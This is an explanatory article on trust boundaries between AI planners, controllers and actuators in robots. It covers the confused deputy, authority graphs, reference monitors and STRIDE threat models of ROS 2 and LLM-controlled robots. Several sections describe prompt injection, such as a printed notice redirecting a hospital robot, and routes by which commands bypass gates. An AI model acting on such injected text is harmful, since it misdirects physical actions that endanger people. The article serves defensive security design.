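# Trust boundaries between AI models, controllers and actuators in robots

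## What it means for one part of a robot to trust another

A robot contains many computers and programs that send one another messages. One program works out where to go, another works out how fast each wheel should turn, and a small circuit board beside each motor supplies the current. A component trusts another when it acts on that component's messages without checking them. Some trust is unavoidable, because a motor's electronics may receive hundreds of commands a second and cannot examine the reasons for each. Trust also determines what can move the robot. If a wheel motor obeys any message that arrives on its cable, anything that can put a message on that cable can drive the robot, including programs that the designers never thought of as driving it.

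Hospital delivery robots show the problem well because they control doors and lifts as well as their own wheels. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes the TUG, which carries up to 1,000 pounds, leaves its docking station when staff summon it over the hospital Wi-Fi, opens doors and calls lifts. Panasonic's *Autonomous Mobility Robot for More Secure and Comfortable Life* (2019) describes HOSPI, which operates lifts and automatic doors over a network. IFR's *Robots give healthcare workers more time to focus on patient care* notes that hospital robots also drive themselves to charging stations.

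### One request, from voice to wheel

Suppose a nurse tells such a robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory on the third floor. This robot is imaginary, but its parts behave as manufacturers and outside analysts have documented. A commercial robot may add checks at any step.

Speech recognition turns a spoken request into text, which goes to a language model. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) modelled a ground robot that relies on a language model in the cloud. In their model, the interface that receives the request checks its form but cannot tell a hostile request from an ordinary one. Another program then combines the request with a description of what the cameras see, notes from earlier tasks and the robot's rules, and sends it all to the language model. The language model assumes, without checking, that the camera description is only a description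 and that the rules have not been changed.

The next job is planning. A planner turns a goal into a sequence of actions, and language models now often do most of this work. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes its plan as text and a second program translates the text into calls to the robot's software. In the analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues, the second program checks that the plan has the right form and matches each step to a skill in the robot's library, but it does not check that speeds and waypoints are within a safe range or that a skill belongs to this errand. A stray step that opens the pharmacy door would therefore pass if the robot's library includes opening doors.

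Navigation software breaks the route into many small velocity commands and sends them to the middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. A common choice is ROS 2, version 2 of the Robot Operating System, running over a messaging protocol called DDS. Programs publish messages on named channels that other programs subscribe to. ROS 2 fixes the type of each message, such as velocity, but it does not check whether the published value is within a declared range, according to *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026); its range check applies when someone sets a parameter. ROS 2 also does not check who is publishing unless the robot's builder has turned on its security features.

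The motion controller subscribes to the velocity channel. Its job is to turn an action into commands for the motors, many times a second. The documentation of ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, a standard controller for robots that steer by driving two sides at different speeds, shows what this involves. The controller reads a forward speed *v* and a turning rate *ω*. With wheels of radius *r* set a distance *d* apart, the wheel speeds follow from geometry:

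left wheel = (*v* − *ωd*/2) / *r*  right wheel = (*v* + *ωd*/2) / *r*

For a robot to drive straight at 0.8 metres per second on wheels with a radius of 10 centimetres, both wheels should turn at 8 radians per second, a little more than one revolution per second. By default, the controller checks only that commands are recent, and it stops the robot if half a second passes without a new one. It can also limit speed and acceleration, but only once someone sets the limits. The documentation lists no setting for which program may send the command.

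The controller sends the wheel speed along a cable to the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor. Many drives follow a standard profile from the industry association CiA, with modes for torque, velocity and position. ICube Robotics' *CANopen over EtherCAT for electrical drives* explains that the target speed is at the same address on all such drives, whichever company made them. This makes parts easier to replace. The address also marks the number as a speed command, but the number doesn't identify its sender. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) reports that many field devices in industrial systems accept commands with weak authentication or none. Once the drive has the target speed, its firmware, the low-level software stored inside it, adjusts the current until the wheel reaches that speed.

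A robot may also have a safety controller, a separate unit that can stop or limit the robot regardless of the motion controller's commands. For instance, it might cut motor power when a laser scanner detects a leg too close to the wheels. The safety controller trusts the scanner's readings and its own stored settings.

Most of the checks along this route concern form, such as whether a sentence or plan is well formed, the message type is right, or the timestamp is recent. The message loses content at every step. By the time it reaches the drive it is the number 8, and nobody could tell from that number whether the nurse asked for the laboratory or the pharmacy. A check of the command's purpose therefore has to happen early, while the message still includes the destination's name. Speed and force can be checked late, which is better because fewer components come after the check.

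### Permission and authority

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that should check any message or file they receive from each other. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one boundary around the planning server and another around the robot. Other robots need different boundaries. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that components from the robot's own developers should not trust third-party components, and that third-party components should not trust one another.

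One example is a robot that follows an object, driving faster the further away the object is. A program tracks the object in the camera image but has no access to the motors. The tracker's permission, meaning what it may do directly, is to publish a position. Yet a malicious tracker can make the robot accelerate by reporting that the object is far away, or turn left by reporting that it is to the left. The tracker's authority, meaning everything it can bring about through components that act on its messages, therefore includes steering.

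A component has unintended authority when it can influence the robot's behavior in a way the designers did not intend. This can happen without any fault in the robot. For example, a tracker that reports an object's position can steer a robot whose software follows that object, even if the reports are correct. If a malicious tracker reports false positions, the software that follows the object still works as its designers intended. A list of permissions would look the same in both cases. One source of unintended authority is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of another program that lacks them.

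### Trusted, authentic, safe: three words that mislead

*What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In practice, people call a component trustworthy when they have reason to think it won't misbehave. Unlike in everyday English, calling a component trusted is not praise. The motor drive in the delivery robot is trusted even if no one has ever examined its firmware.

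Not everyone uses "trusted" this way. Moulard and colleagues call a component trusted when the robot's developer or a vetted partner built and tested it, which is closer to Anderson's "trustworthy". Calling a component untrusted can also hide how much the robot depends on it. Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted adviser throughout, but in the system they analyse no other component checks whether its plan is safe. By Anderson's definition, the model is one of the most trusted parts of the robot, and it will remain so until someone adds a check that can refuse its plans.

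Authentication, which establishes who sent a command, also needs separating from authorisation, which establishes whether that sender may ask for it. The US standards institute NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. One of its definitions of authorisation is verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. ROS 2 uses three files to establish a program's identity and three others to set out its permissions. According to the ROS documentation, these protections stay off until someone turns on a master switch. Even then, a program with faulty security files starts without protection unless the builder also chooses strict enforcement.

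Authentication alone does little to protect a robot from misleading text in its surroundings, because a planner that has read a misleading notice is still the genuine planner, and its messages carry a valid signature. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. A printed notice says that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, but nobody with the authority to order that delivery has done so. The proposed remedy relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of information entered the system. A destination read from a camera image keeps the label "camera", however reasonable the text looks, and a rule can then bar camera text from changing the destination.

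That delivery is safe in the ordinary engineering sense but insecure. Safety traditionally concerns accidents and random faults, while security concerns deliberate attacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that accidents and attacks on robots often have the same result. A hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same false reading in a distance sensor, and the same collision. The difference matters most when estimating likelihood. An engineer can estimate how often a relay sticks by chance, but that estimate doesn't cover an attacker who makes it stick when it will do the most harm.

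### Motion, energy and access

An actuator is a part that acts on the world. Moulard and colleagues restrict the term to devices that produce physical motion, but a delivery robot also depends on relays and locks, so the wider meaning is more useful here. Commands to actuators fall into three groups, and limiting one group does little to restrict the others.

Motion is the familiar case. A velocity command turns the wheels, and the robot could hit something or crush someone's foot. A speed limit or an independent stop reduces that danger.

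Power is controlled through different parts, such as the relays that connect the battery to the motors and the charger to the battery. When the robot reaches its dock, a command closes a relay and charging current flows. A component that can open the main relay can stop the robot anywhere without sending a wheel command. Stopping may be the right response when someone steps in front of the robot, but the wrong one when the robot and its cargo weigh half a tonne and are blocking a fire door.

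Access is different again because the door or lift belongs to the building, so the robot can only request it. Anyone nearby can also walk through a door opened for the robot, even if they have nothing to do with its errand. *RMF does not send a command to board the lift*, a post by a developer using the name MrOCW, shows a lift request from Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates robots with buildings. The request specifies a lift, a floor, a door state and a session, with the robot's name in the session field. Something else has to verify that the request came from that robot. For doors, according to OSRF, the same software includes an adapter that receives requests and passes on only those it determines to be safe. If another program sends a request directly to the door, the adapter reverses it, which is a real check but happens only after the request has reached the door.

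### Seven paths for a command or a change

To find out what can command a robot, an analyst has to consider both the messages that move it now and the changes that would alter how it responds later. These messages and changes arrive by seven main paths, which overlap.

- Digital interfaces, such as phone apps, web pages, cloud services and maintenance ports, let people and other systems send commands from outside.
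- The AI model can turn text, speech or images from an untrusted source into instructions, an effect known as prompt injection.
- Firmware determines what a drive or main board does with each command, so replacing it changes the effect of every later command.
- Identity becomes a path when a stolen password, a copied key or an unverified name lets one party give orders as another.
- Updates bring in new software, settings and models, and *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) reports that some industrial controllers install firmware without verifying that it is authentic.
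- Middleware can carry a command from any program that reaches it: *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) records that the internal ROS network of several MiR mobile robots had no authentication, so anyone on that network could take control.
- The controller depends on stored settings as well as on incoming commands, and a changed setting can alter the motion while every command stays the same.

The controller path is the least obvious. The controller calculates how fast to turn the wheels by dividing the requested speed by the wheel radius in its settings file. If the file gives 5 centimetres for a wheel that measures 10, the wheels turn twice as fast as they should, and a request for 0.8 metres per second produces 1.6. The ROS documentation warns that a wrong radius makes the robot faster or slower than expected. A speed limit in the same controller would not catch the error, because it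 applies to the requested speed, before the division. The controller's estimate of the robot's speed would also look normal, because it multiplies wheel rotation by the same wrong radius. Only a measurement that does not depend on that setting, such as a laser scanner's view of the passing walls, would expose the error.

### Two ways to connect an AI model to motors

For the nurse's request, the language model wrote a plan and other software carried it out. The important trust boundary lies directly after the model, where the plan is still a short list of named places, objects and actions. A gate is a check outside the model that accepts or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. Here it can compare "go to the laboratory" with the errand the nurse ordered. The plan has few steps, so the gate has time to check them, and a person could read them too. Below the gate, an ordinary motion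 controller still determines how the wheels turn.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. It does not need to write a plan first, so the trust boundary moves down to the point where the model's output enters the motion controller. A gate there receives speeds or joint positions many times a second. It can block a movement that is too fast or leaves a permitted area, but it has little information for determining whether the gripper is closing on the right package.

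Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between planners that leave conventional software in control of the limits, because they work outside the control loop or only give advice that a person approves, and learned models inside the loop, which do not. Such a model's output is sampled from a probability distribution, its computing time varies with the input, and its messages compete with others for the network. Lee and colleagues propose that the builder declare a permitted range of outputs, a computing budget and the conditions in which the model works reliably, and that the middleware enforce all three. ROS 2 can record much of this but has no mechanism to enforce it on each output. Their paper sketches such a mechanism but does not build it.

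One robot can also combine the two arrangements, with a language model choosing the errand and a vision-language-action model moving the arm. That robot needs a check in both places, because the information that identifies a wrong errand appears at a different point from the information that identifies a dangerous movement.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of work provide evidence on these questions, and some support stronger claims than others. Theory shows how permissions combine into authority. Threat models list the attacks that could cross each boundary in a design, but do not show that anyone has carried them out. Inspections of commercial robots show how particular products connect their parts. Laboratory attacks show that a connection can be exploited in practice, usually on one machine under favourable conditions. Experiments on AI planners measure how often a model follows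 an instruction it should have ignored, and the rates can change with the next model. Investigations of accidents and attacks show what happened outside the laboratory, but only in cases that somebody noticed. Tests of defences measure how well a limit or a permission check holds against the attacks tried.

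## Theory: how permissions add up to authority nobody granted

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) represents permissions in a computer as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a domain, roughly a program or user with its own set of powers, and each column is an object to be protected, such as a file. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object, such as read or write it. In a matrix for the delivery robot, the columns would include the wheel motors, the charging relay and the pharmacy door. An auditor checking what can turn the wheels could read down the column for the wheel motors, find a single entry for the motion controller, and stop there.

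The auditor would have missed most of the authority, despite finding the permission. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain the difference with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can read the passwords even though his row of the access matrix is empty. His authority comes partly from the permissions (Alice may read the file and talk to Bob) and partly from Alice's behaviour, which an access matrix does not record.

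The idea goes back to *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979), which separated access by right from access in fact. In one of its examples, Charlie copies a private file into a shared mailbox for Baker. Abel can obtain the right to read the mailbox and so get the contents too, perhaps without Charlie realising. The paper's rules describe how information spreads as people read it. In a robot, commands are the greater worry, and they travel through shared places in much the same way.

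### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

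Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong, though unchanged, when somebody later granted the licence.

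Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and being unable to state which one a request relied on. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and the fix did not extend neatly to things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such capability to give.

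Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the confused deputy a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation *o* on a resource *r*. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege such that:

1. *U* does not hold (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* does hold (*o*, *r*);
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, *D* carries out (*o*, *r*).

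The definition can apply even when the user is not malicious and the deputy is not faulty. Read too literally, it covers every useful robot, because a nurse can make the wheel motors turn by requesting a delivery, without having direct permission to control them. Gallo avoids this by including in a user's privileges both the operations the user performs directly and those the user is entitled to cause. For example, a nurse may be entitled to have the robot deliver to the laboratory but not to have it open the pharmacy. Someone must list these entitlements before anyone can tell whether a deputy is confused.

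### Authority as a graph

A drawing makes indirect authority easier to find. Put down a node for every component and draw an arrow from *u* to *v* if *u* can make *v* act. Let *R* be the set of resources that matter, such as wheels, relays and doors, and write *u* ⇝ *r* when some chain of arrows leads from *u* to *r*. Then:

Authority(*u*) = { *r* in *R* : *u* ⇝ *r* }

Unintended(*u*) = Authority(*u*) − Intended(*u*)

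The first set comes from tracing arrows. The set Intended(*u*) has to come from the designers.

Take a robot with four nodes: a voice service, a message bus, a motion controller and the wheel motors. The voice service publishes the words it recognises on the bus, for other programs to read. The motion controller reads velocity commands from the same bus and drives the motors. The bus is unprotected, so any program on it can publish any kind of message under any name. The access matrix looks harmless:

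| | Message bus | Wheel motors |
|---|---|---|
| Voice service | publish | nothing |
| Motion controller | read | command |

The arrows run from voice service to bus, from bus to motion controller, and from motion controller to wheels, so the voice service's authority is {wheels}. The designers intended it to have no authority over motion, so its unintended authority is also {wheels}. Nobody granted this authority directly; one engineer let the voice service publish text, another let the controller read velocities, and both decisions were reasonable. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the general hazard that separately written programs, once combined, may interfere destructively in ways nobody anticipated.

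Lampson's paper already described a fix. In its idealised message system, the system puts the sender's identity at the front of every message, and the sender cannot alter it. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. A motion controller on a bus that did this could accept velocities only from the navigation program. On the drawing, the single bus node would split into one channel per sender, and the voice service's channel would no longer lead to the wheels.

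The formula can also overstate authority. If *u* can make *v* act and *v* can make *w* act, *u* may still be unable to make *v* act on *w*. For example, the voice service may only be able to make the motion controller report its temperature. Miller and Shapiro point out that a bound computed from the arrangement of permissions alone can reliably rule out authority but can't confirm it, and that an analyst can tighten the bound by also considering how the programs behave. Here the analyst would split the controller into two nodes, one that reports and one that drives, and connect the voice service only to the first.

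### When the software changes

The four-node graph is fixed, but a real robot receives new programs and permissions. It would be useful to know in advance whether any series of these changes could give the voice service a right to the wheels.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given access matrix, leaks a given right. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not hold it before. Their model consists of the matrix and a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys rows and columns.

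The proof builds a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix, and ownership rights link each subject to the next. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Commands reproduce the machine's moves. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

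Harrison and colleagues say the theorem leaves open whether one can settle the question for a particular system, or even for a whole class of systems, though people often take it to mean more. They show that the question is decidable if no command can create anything new, although the worst cases are probably too slow to compute. It is also decidable when each command performs only one operation, a restriction they call "not terribly realistic".

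The take-grant model gets a much better result by fixing the rules in advance. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* lists four. A subject with a "take" right over a node may copy that node's rights to other things. A subject with a "grant" right over a node may pass its own rights to that node. A subject may also create a new node or give up rights it holds. Under these rules, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether *x* can ever acquire a right over *y*, even if subjects create new nodes without limit. Rights travel only along take and grant edges, so the algorithm only has to look for suitable paths. Creating nodes doesn't change this, because a new node starts out attached only to its creator and cannot join parts of the graph that had no connection. Real systems may not fit such a simple model, but a Purdue doctoral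 thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concludes that with some extensions the model can be used to find security flaws in existing ones.

Builders should still audit a robot's permissions despite the undecidability result. Between updates the graph is finite and fixed, so a short program can trace every arrow in it. The result matters when a builder wants a guarantee about all future versions. If installation scripts may rewrite permissions under whatever conditions their authors choose, no general method can determine for every such scheme whether the voice service will ever reach the wheels. A builder can avoid the problem by restricting the scripts, for example by allowing a new program only those rights that its installer already holds and explicitly passes on. The alternative is to trace the arrows again after each update, including updates that change only permissions, since a change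 of that kind broke the compiler at Tymshare.

### A check with no way around it

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what is allowed. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

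The report evaluates a Honeywell system of the time against these conditions. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because the system suspended it while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system did not meet the conditions for a monitor either. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration teams had repeatedly broken into it.

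"Always invoked" means that every path on the authority graph from an unchecked component to an actuator passes through the monitor. A gate that inspects a planner's list of steps fails this condition if the planner can also publish on the velocity channel, however good the gate's rules are. The size condition rules out using a large AI model as the monitor, because nobody can test such a model completely, though it can still be useful as an extra reviewer. Anderson's 1972 report also described the weakness of the unprotected bus as it appeared in computer networks, where each machine accepted the others' messages on the assumption that the senders were reliable, so one captured machine could compromise them all.

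Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar thinking into design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the privileges it legitimately needs.

Miller and Shapiro ask whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority, and argue that the difference is enormous. The voice service has only the one permission it needs, to publish on the bus, but it can still drive the robot. They compare two ways of copying a file in Unix. The command *cp* receives two file names as text, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The command *cat*, used with redirection, receives two files that are already open and needs no access to any others. Similarly, a robot's planner could have permanent permission to open every door in the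 hospital, or it could receive a pass for one door with each errand.

### Size, surroundings and time

A program either may or may not read a file, but authority over a robot's wheels also depends on how fast a component may drive them. A robot's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so a 60 kg robot carries 67.5 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 270 joules at 3 metres per second. If one component may drive the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second and another at up to 3, the second can cause a collision with four times as much energy.

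The graph can include this if each arrow carries a limit. Along one path the lowest limit governs, and an attacker would use the most generous path:

Maximum speed(*u*) = the highest value, over all paths from *u* to the wheels, of the lowest speed limit on that path

Suppose the planner reaches the wheels only through navigation software that allows 1.5 metres per second, while the motor drives themselves allow 3. The planner then has authority over 67.5 joules. The voice service was never meant to move the robot, but it has authority over 270 joules because its messages go over the bus straight to the motion controller. This calculation assumes that no component increases the speed it is given, although a controller with the wrong wheel radius in its settings can do so.

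A robot's surroundings are a bigger problem for the theory. Miller and Shapiro divide the world into a computer system and an outside, which devices connect to "by unexplained means". They can prove that two unconnected parts inside the system will never become connected. But in a robot, messages can leave through one device and come back through another. The printed notice in Chepuri and Srivastava's example reaches the planner through a camera, so the graph needs a node for anyone who can tape paper to a wall. One robot's loudspeaker might play an order that another robot's microphone picks up. A robot arm could stop a vehicle it isn't wired to by putting a box in front of the vehicle's laser scanner.

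A check establishes only that an action was acceptable when the check ran. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an example from automated trading. A system approves an order under version 41 of an agent's authority and puts it in a queue. New evidence then cuts the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A worker that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it anyway. The paper proposes recording the authority version with each approval and checking again, at the last point before the action takes effect, that this version is still current.

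A robot can use the same idea, but its situation can change without anyone issuing a new version. At 1.5 metres per second it travels 75 centimetres in half a second, and in that time a person can step into a corridor that was clear. Researchers have exploited a gap between check and use in a surgical robot. Refusing a command late also helps less than it does in trading, where a rejected order is never carried out, because the robot still has to dissipate the energy from its previous command.

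### Applying the theory to AI agents

In 2026 several groups returned to these ideas because AI agents, language models that call software tools, closely fit the description of a deputy. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. They recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. The taped-up notice appears only in the second graph, because nobody delegated anything to it. A check just before the agent acts should use both graphs.

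The second graph is hard to complete. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. A perfect check would therefore have to identify which input the model was following, and that information is somewhere inside a neural network. The paper defines an ideal function that would supply it, but acknowledges that a perfect version may not exist.

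Gallo's approach leaves the model's reasons aside and limits what a request can achieve. Each request starts with a set of privileges *C*₀ chosen from those of the person who made it, and every later step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

*C*₀ ⊇ *C*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *C*ₙ

If the nurse's request carries only "deliver to the laboratory", a planner that tries to open the pharmacy on that request will fail, even if it holds the pharmacy privilege for other errands. How much this helps depends on how narrow the request's initial permissions are. A request that carries "deliver anywhere on this floor" would let the false notice redirect the package. The model also requires a translation wherever one step describes actions in different terms from the next, and Gallo assumes that translation exists. This is a strong assumption for a robot, because someone has to specify which wheel speeds count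 as "deliver to the laboratory".

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured authority in three software agents, none of which controlled a robot. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out which combinations of participants could bring each one about. The coding agent Codex could reach 597 of them in the modes that ask for approval and all 599 in its "Full Access" mode, but the share that the AI could reach without anyone else's agreement rose from 53% to 100%. A second agent, OpenCode, could reach the same 537 outcomes in its planning mode, which restricts ordinary file editing, as in its unrestricted mode, because the AI could still run shell commands. Similarly, blocking a robot planner's "drive" function would achieve little if the planner could still publish velocities.

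The method also covers outcomes that need two participants at once, which simple arrows cannot represent. If the wheels turn only when the motion controller commands them and the safety controller leaves the power on, neither controller can move the robot alone, so the analyst has to record the pair.

### Arrows nobody drew

All of these analyses assume that the arrows in the model match the real system. Bishop calls a model safe if it allows no forbidden transfer, and a system secure only if it also implements such a model correctly. He notes that people prove safety far more often than security. Bishop and Snyder accept that real systems may transfer information in ways their rules do not capture. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels, which are routes that the system's rules do not recognise as communication, and Chen and colleagues can measure only the outcomes on their list.

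The objection is sound, especially when the graph shows no path, because that result is only as reliable as the search for arrows, and a forgotten maintenance port won't appear on the graph. If the graph does show a path, an engineer can test it on the machine by sending a message at one end and watching the other. The cautious approach is to start with an arrow between any two components that share a cable, a battery, a password or a room, and to erase an arrow only when somebody has shown that influence cannot pass. The first drawing will usually show that nearly everything can reach the wheels. Most of the work is then erasing arrows, and much of it requires access to the actual robot.

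## Threat models: listing every crossing on a diagram

Threat modelling is a systematic way to find the arrows that cross trust boundaries. An analyst draws a diagram of the system, goes through it piece by piece, and writes down what an attacker could do at each point. Engineers can do this before the robot is built, while the design is still easy to change.

### The drawing and the checklist

Most threat models start from a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. A process is running software, such as a planner. A data store holds information, such as a map or a settings file. An external entity is a person or system outside the designers' control, such as a nurse or a cloud service. Data flows are the arrows connecting these elements. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes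 how an analyst first draws the whole system as one process surrounded by its users and outside services, then splits that process into its parts.

A data flow arrow shows that information travels from one element to another, whether or not the receiver acts on it. This makes it different from an arrow in an authority graph. For example, a temperature log that no program reads is a data flow, but it gives its sender no authority.

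The commonest checklist for going over the diagram is STRIDE. Karachristou and Clark, in *Impact of security on safety*, credit it to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg in 1999. Each letter stands for a type of threat:

- **Spoofing** is passing as another person or program. A laptop might publish velocities under the navigation program's name.
- **Tampering** is altering data without permission, such as the wheel radius in a settings file.
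- **Repudiation** is being able to deny an action afterwards. If the pharmacy door opens and no log records who asked, anyone can deny it.
- **Information disclosure** is letting data reach someone who should not have it, such as video of a ward.
- **Denial of service** is making something unavailable, for instance by flooding the message bus so that commands arrive late.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers beyond those granted, as when a voice service drives the wheels.

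Not every type applies to every element. Scandariato and colleagues reproduce the standard table:

| Element | Types to consider |
|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

Nagaraja and colleagues use a version that adds repudiation for data stores, which makes sense if the store holds logs.

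An analyst can go through the diagram one element at a time or one interaction at a time, taking the sender, the flow and the receiver together. The second way suits trust boundaries. Suppose a planning server sends a robot a command over Wi-Fi to go to the laboratory at 0.8 metres per second. Someone could raise the speed in transit (tampering), read the destination (information disclosure) or jam the Wi-Fi (denial of service). Another computer could pose as the server (spoofing), and the server might keep no record of the command (repudiation). The robot might also accept destinations from a program that only has permission to report the battery level (elevation of privilege). For each threat, the analyst writes down a remedy or a reason why it does not apply.

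Analysts disagree about which STRIDE category a threat belongs in. Karachristou and Clark, who applied STRIDE to a robot arm in a welding cell, list an altered motor command under denial of service, while Moulard and colleagues count it as tampering. This disagreement does little harm as long as the threat is listed somewhere.

### The ROS 2 threat model

Moulard and colleagues wrote their threat model for ROS 2 robots in 2019 and last revised it in 2021, and it is still labelled a draft. It begins with three lists. The actors are the people and systems that interact with the robot: its user, its developer, another robot nearby, a remote operator, a cloud developer and a cloud service. The model records whether each actor is physically near the robot, because those nearby can get hurt. The assets, which are the things that need protecting, include physical safety, the integrity of motor commands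 and the privacy of camera data. The entry points are the robot's internal channels, administration tools, remote applications, software deployment, sensors and physical ports.

Sensors are easy to leave off a list of crossings because engineers think of them as how the robot observes the world and seldom as an entry point for attackers. An attacker who can arrange what a camera sees can put data into the robot without touching its network.

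The object tracker shows why trusted components should not trust untrusted ones. This program can steer a robot that follows an object by reporting a false position for it. Moulard and colleagues list other harms from the same program. It could send the user's video elsewhere, or use so much memory and processing time that the rest of the robot stops working properly. Their remedy is a sandbox, which restricts the files, connections and computing power a program can use. A sandbox works well against these other harms, but it doesn't prevent false positions, because the tracker's job is to publish positions. To limit the harm from a false position, the program that follows the object needs its own cap on speed and acceleration, or a second source for the object's position.

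Files can also control what a robot does. A ROS robot usually stores a description of its body, including how far each joint may turn, in a file on its disk. Moulard and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets into the file system could remove those limits and destroy the robot. The motion software therefore trusts everyone who can write to that file, although nobody may have seen saving it there as a decision about trust. A mechanical stop on the joint does not depend on the file. On a data flow diagram the file is a data store, so the checklist prompts the analyst to consider tampering. If the analyst treats the file as configuration and leaves it off the diagram, the checklist will not reveal the omission.

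Moulard and colleagues also score each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a maximum of 15. An unauthorised change to the settings scores 15, draining the battery scores 14, and sending a command that triggers the emergency stop scores 11. A user accidentally misconfiguring the robot also scores 15, but has no STRIDE type because STRIDE has no category for honest mistakes.

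The scores are less useful for a particular robot. In the general table, spoofing a component's identity gets the lowest mark for exploitability. Moulard and colleagues also apply the list to TurtleBot 3, a small teaching robot that a person drives with an Xbox controller through a second computer. They call the same threat trivial to carry out on this robot unless someone has turned on ROS 2's security features. With those features on, an attacker needs a stolen key or a program that already has permission to publish velocities. Moulard and colleagues leave that risk to whoever writes the permissions file, which determines who can drive the robot, and warn that writing it by hand is error-prone.

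### Six crossings around a language model

The ROS 2 model has no entry for a planner that reads instructions in plain language. Nagaraja and colleagues supplied one in April 2026. In their model of a ground robot, data crosses the two trust boundaries, one around the planning server and one around the robot, in six places:

| Crossing | What passes | One threat listed there |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Tasks in, status reports out | An altered report hides unsafe behaviour from the operator |
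| Server and language model | Prompts out, plans back | A well-formed plan orders full speed in a confined space |
| Building camera and server | Video | Someone substitutes another video source |
| Outside services and the server or model | Maps, weather, site information | A false map corrupts the plan |
| Server and robot | Commands out, sensor data back | An old command arrives again when it is no longer safe |
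| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations back | A deceptive sign makes blocked ground look passable |

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted adviser, so they consider every plan it returns possibly unsafe, even if nobody has attacked the model. They sort threats into ordinary network attacks, inputs that fool machine perception, and attacks through language such as prompt injection. All three involve the wireless link between server and robot. Encrypting that link would stop an outsider from changing messages, but a camera image containing misleading text would still get through.

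The study traces three attacks from the attacker's entry to the robot's movement, because a list of crossings does not show how an attack at one crossing leads to damage at another.

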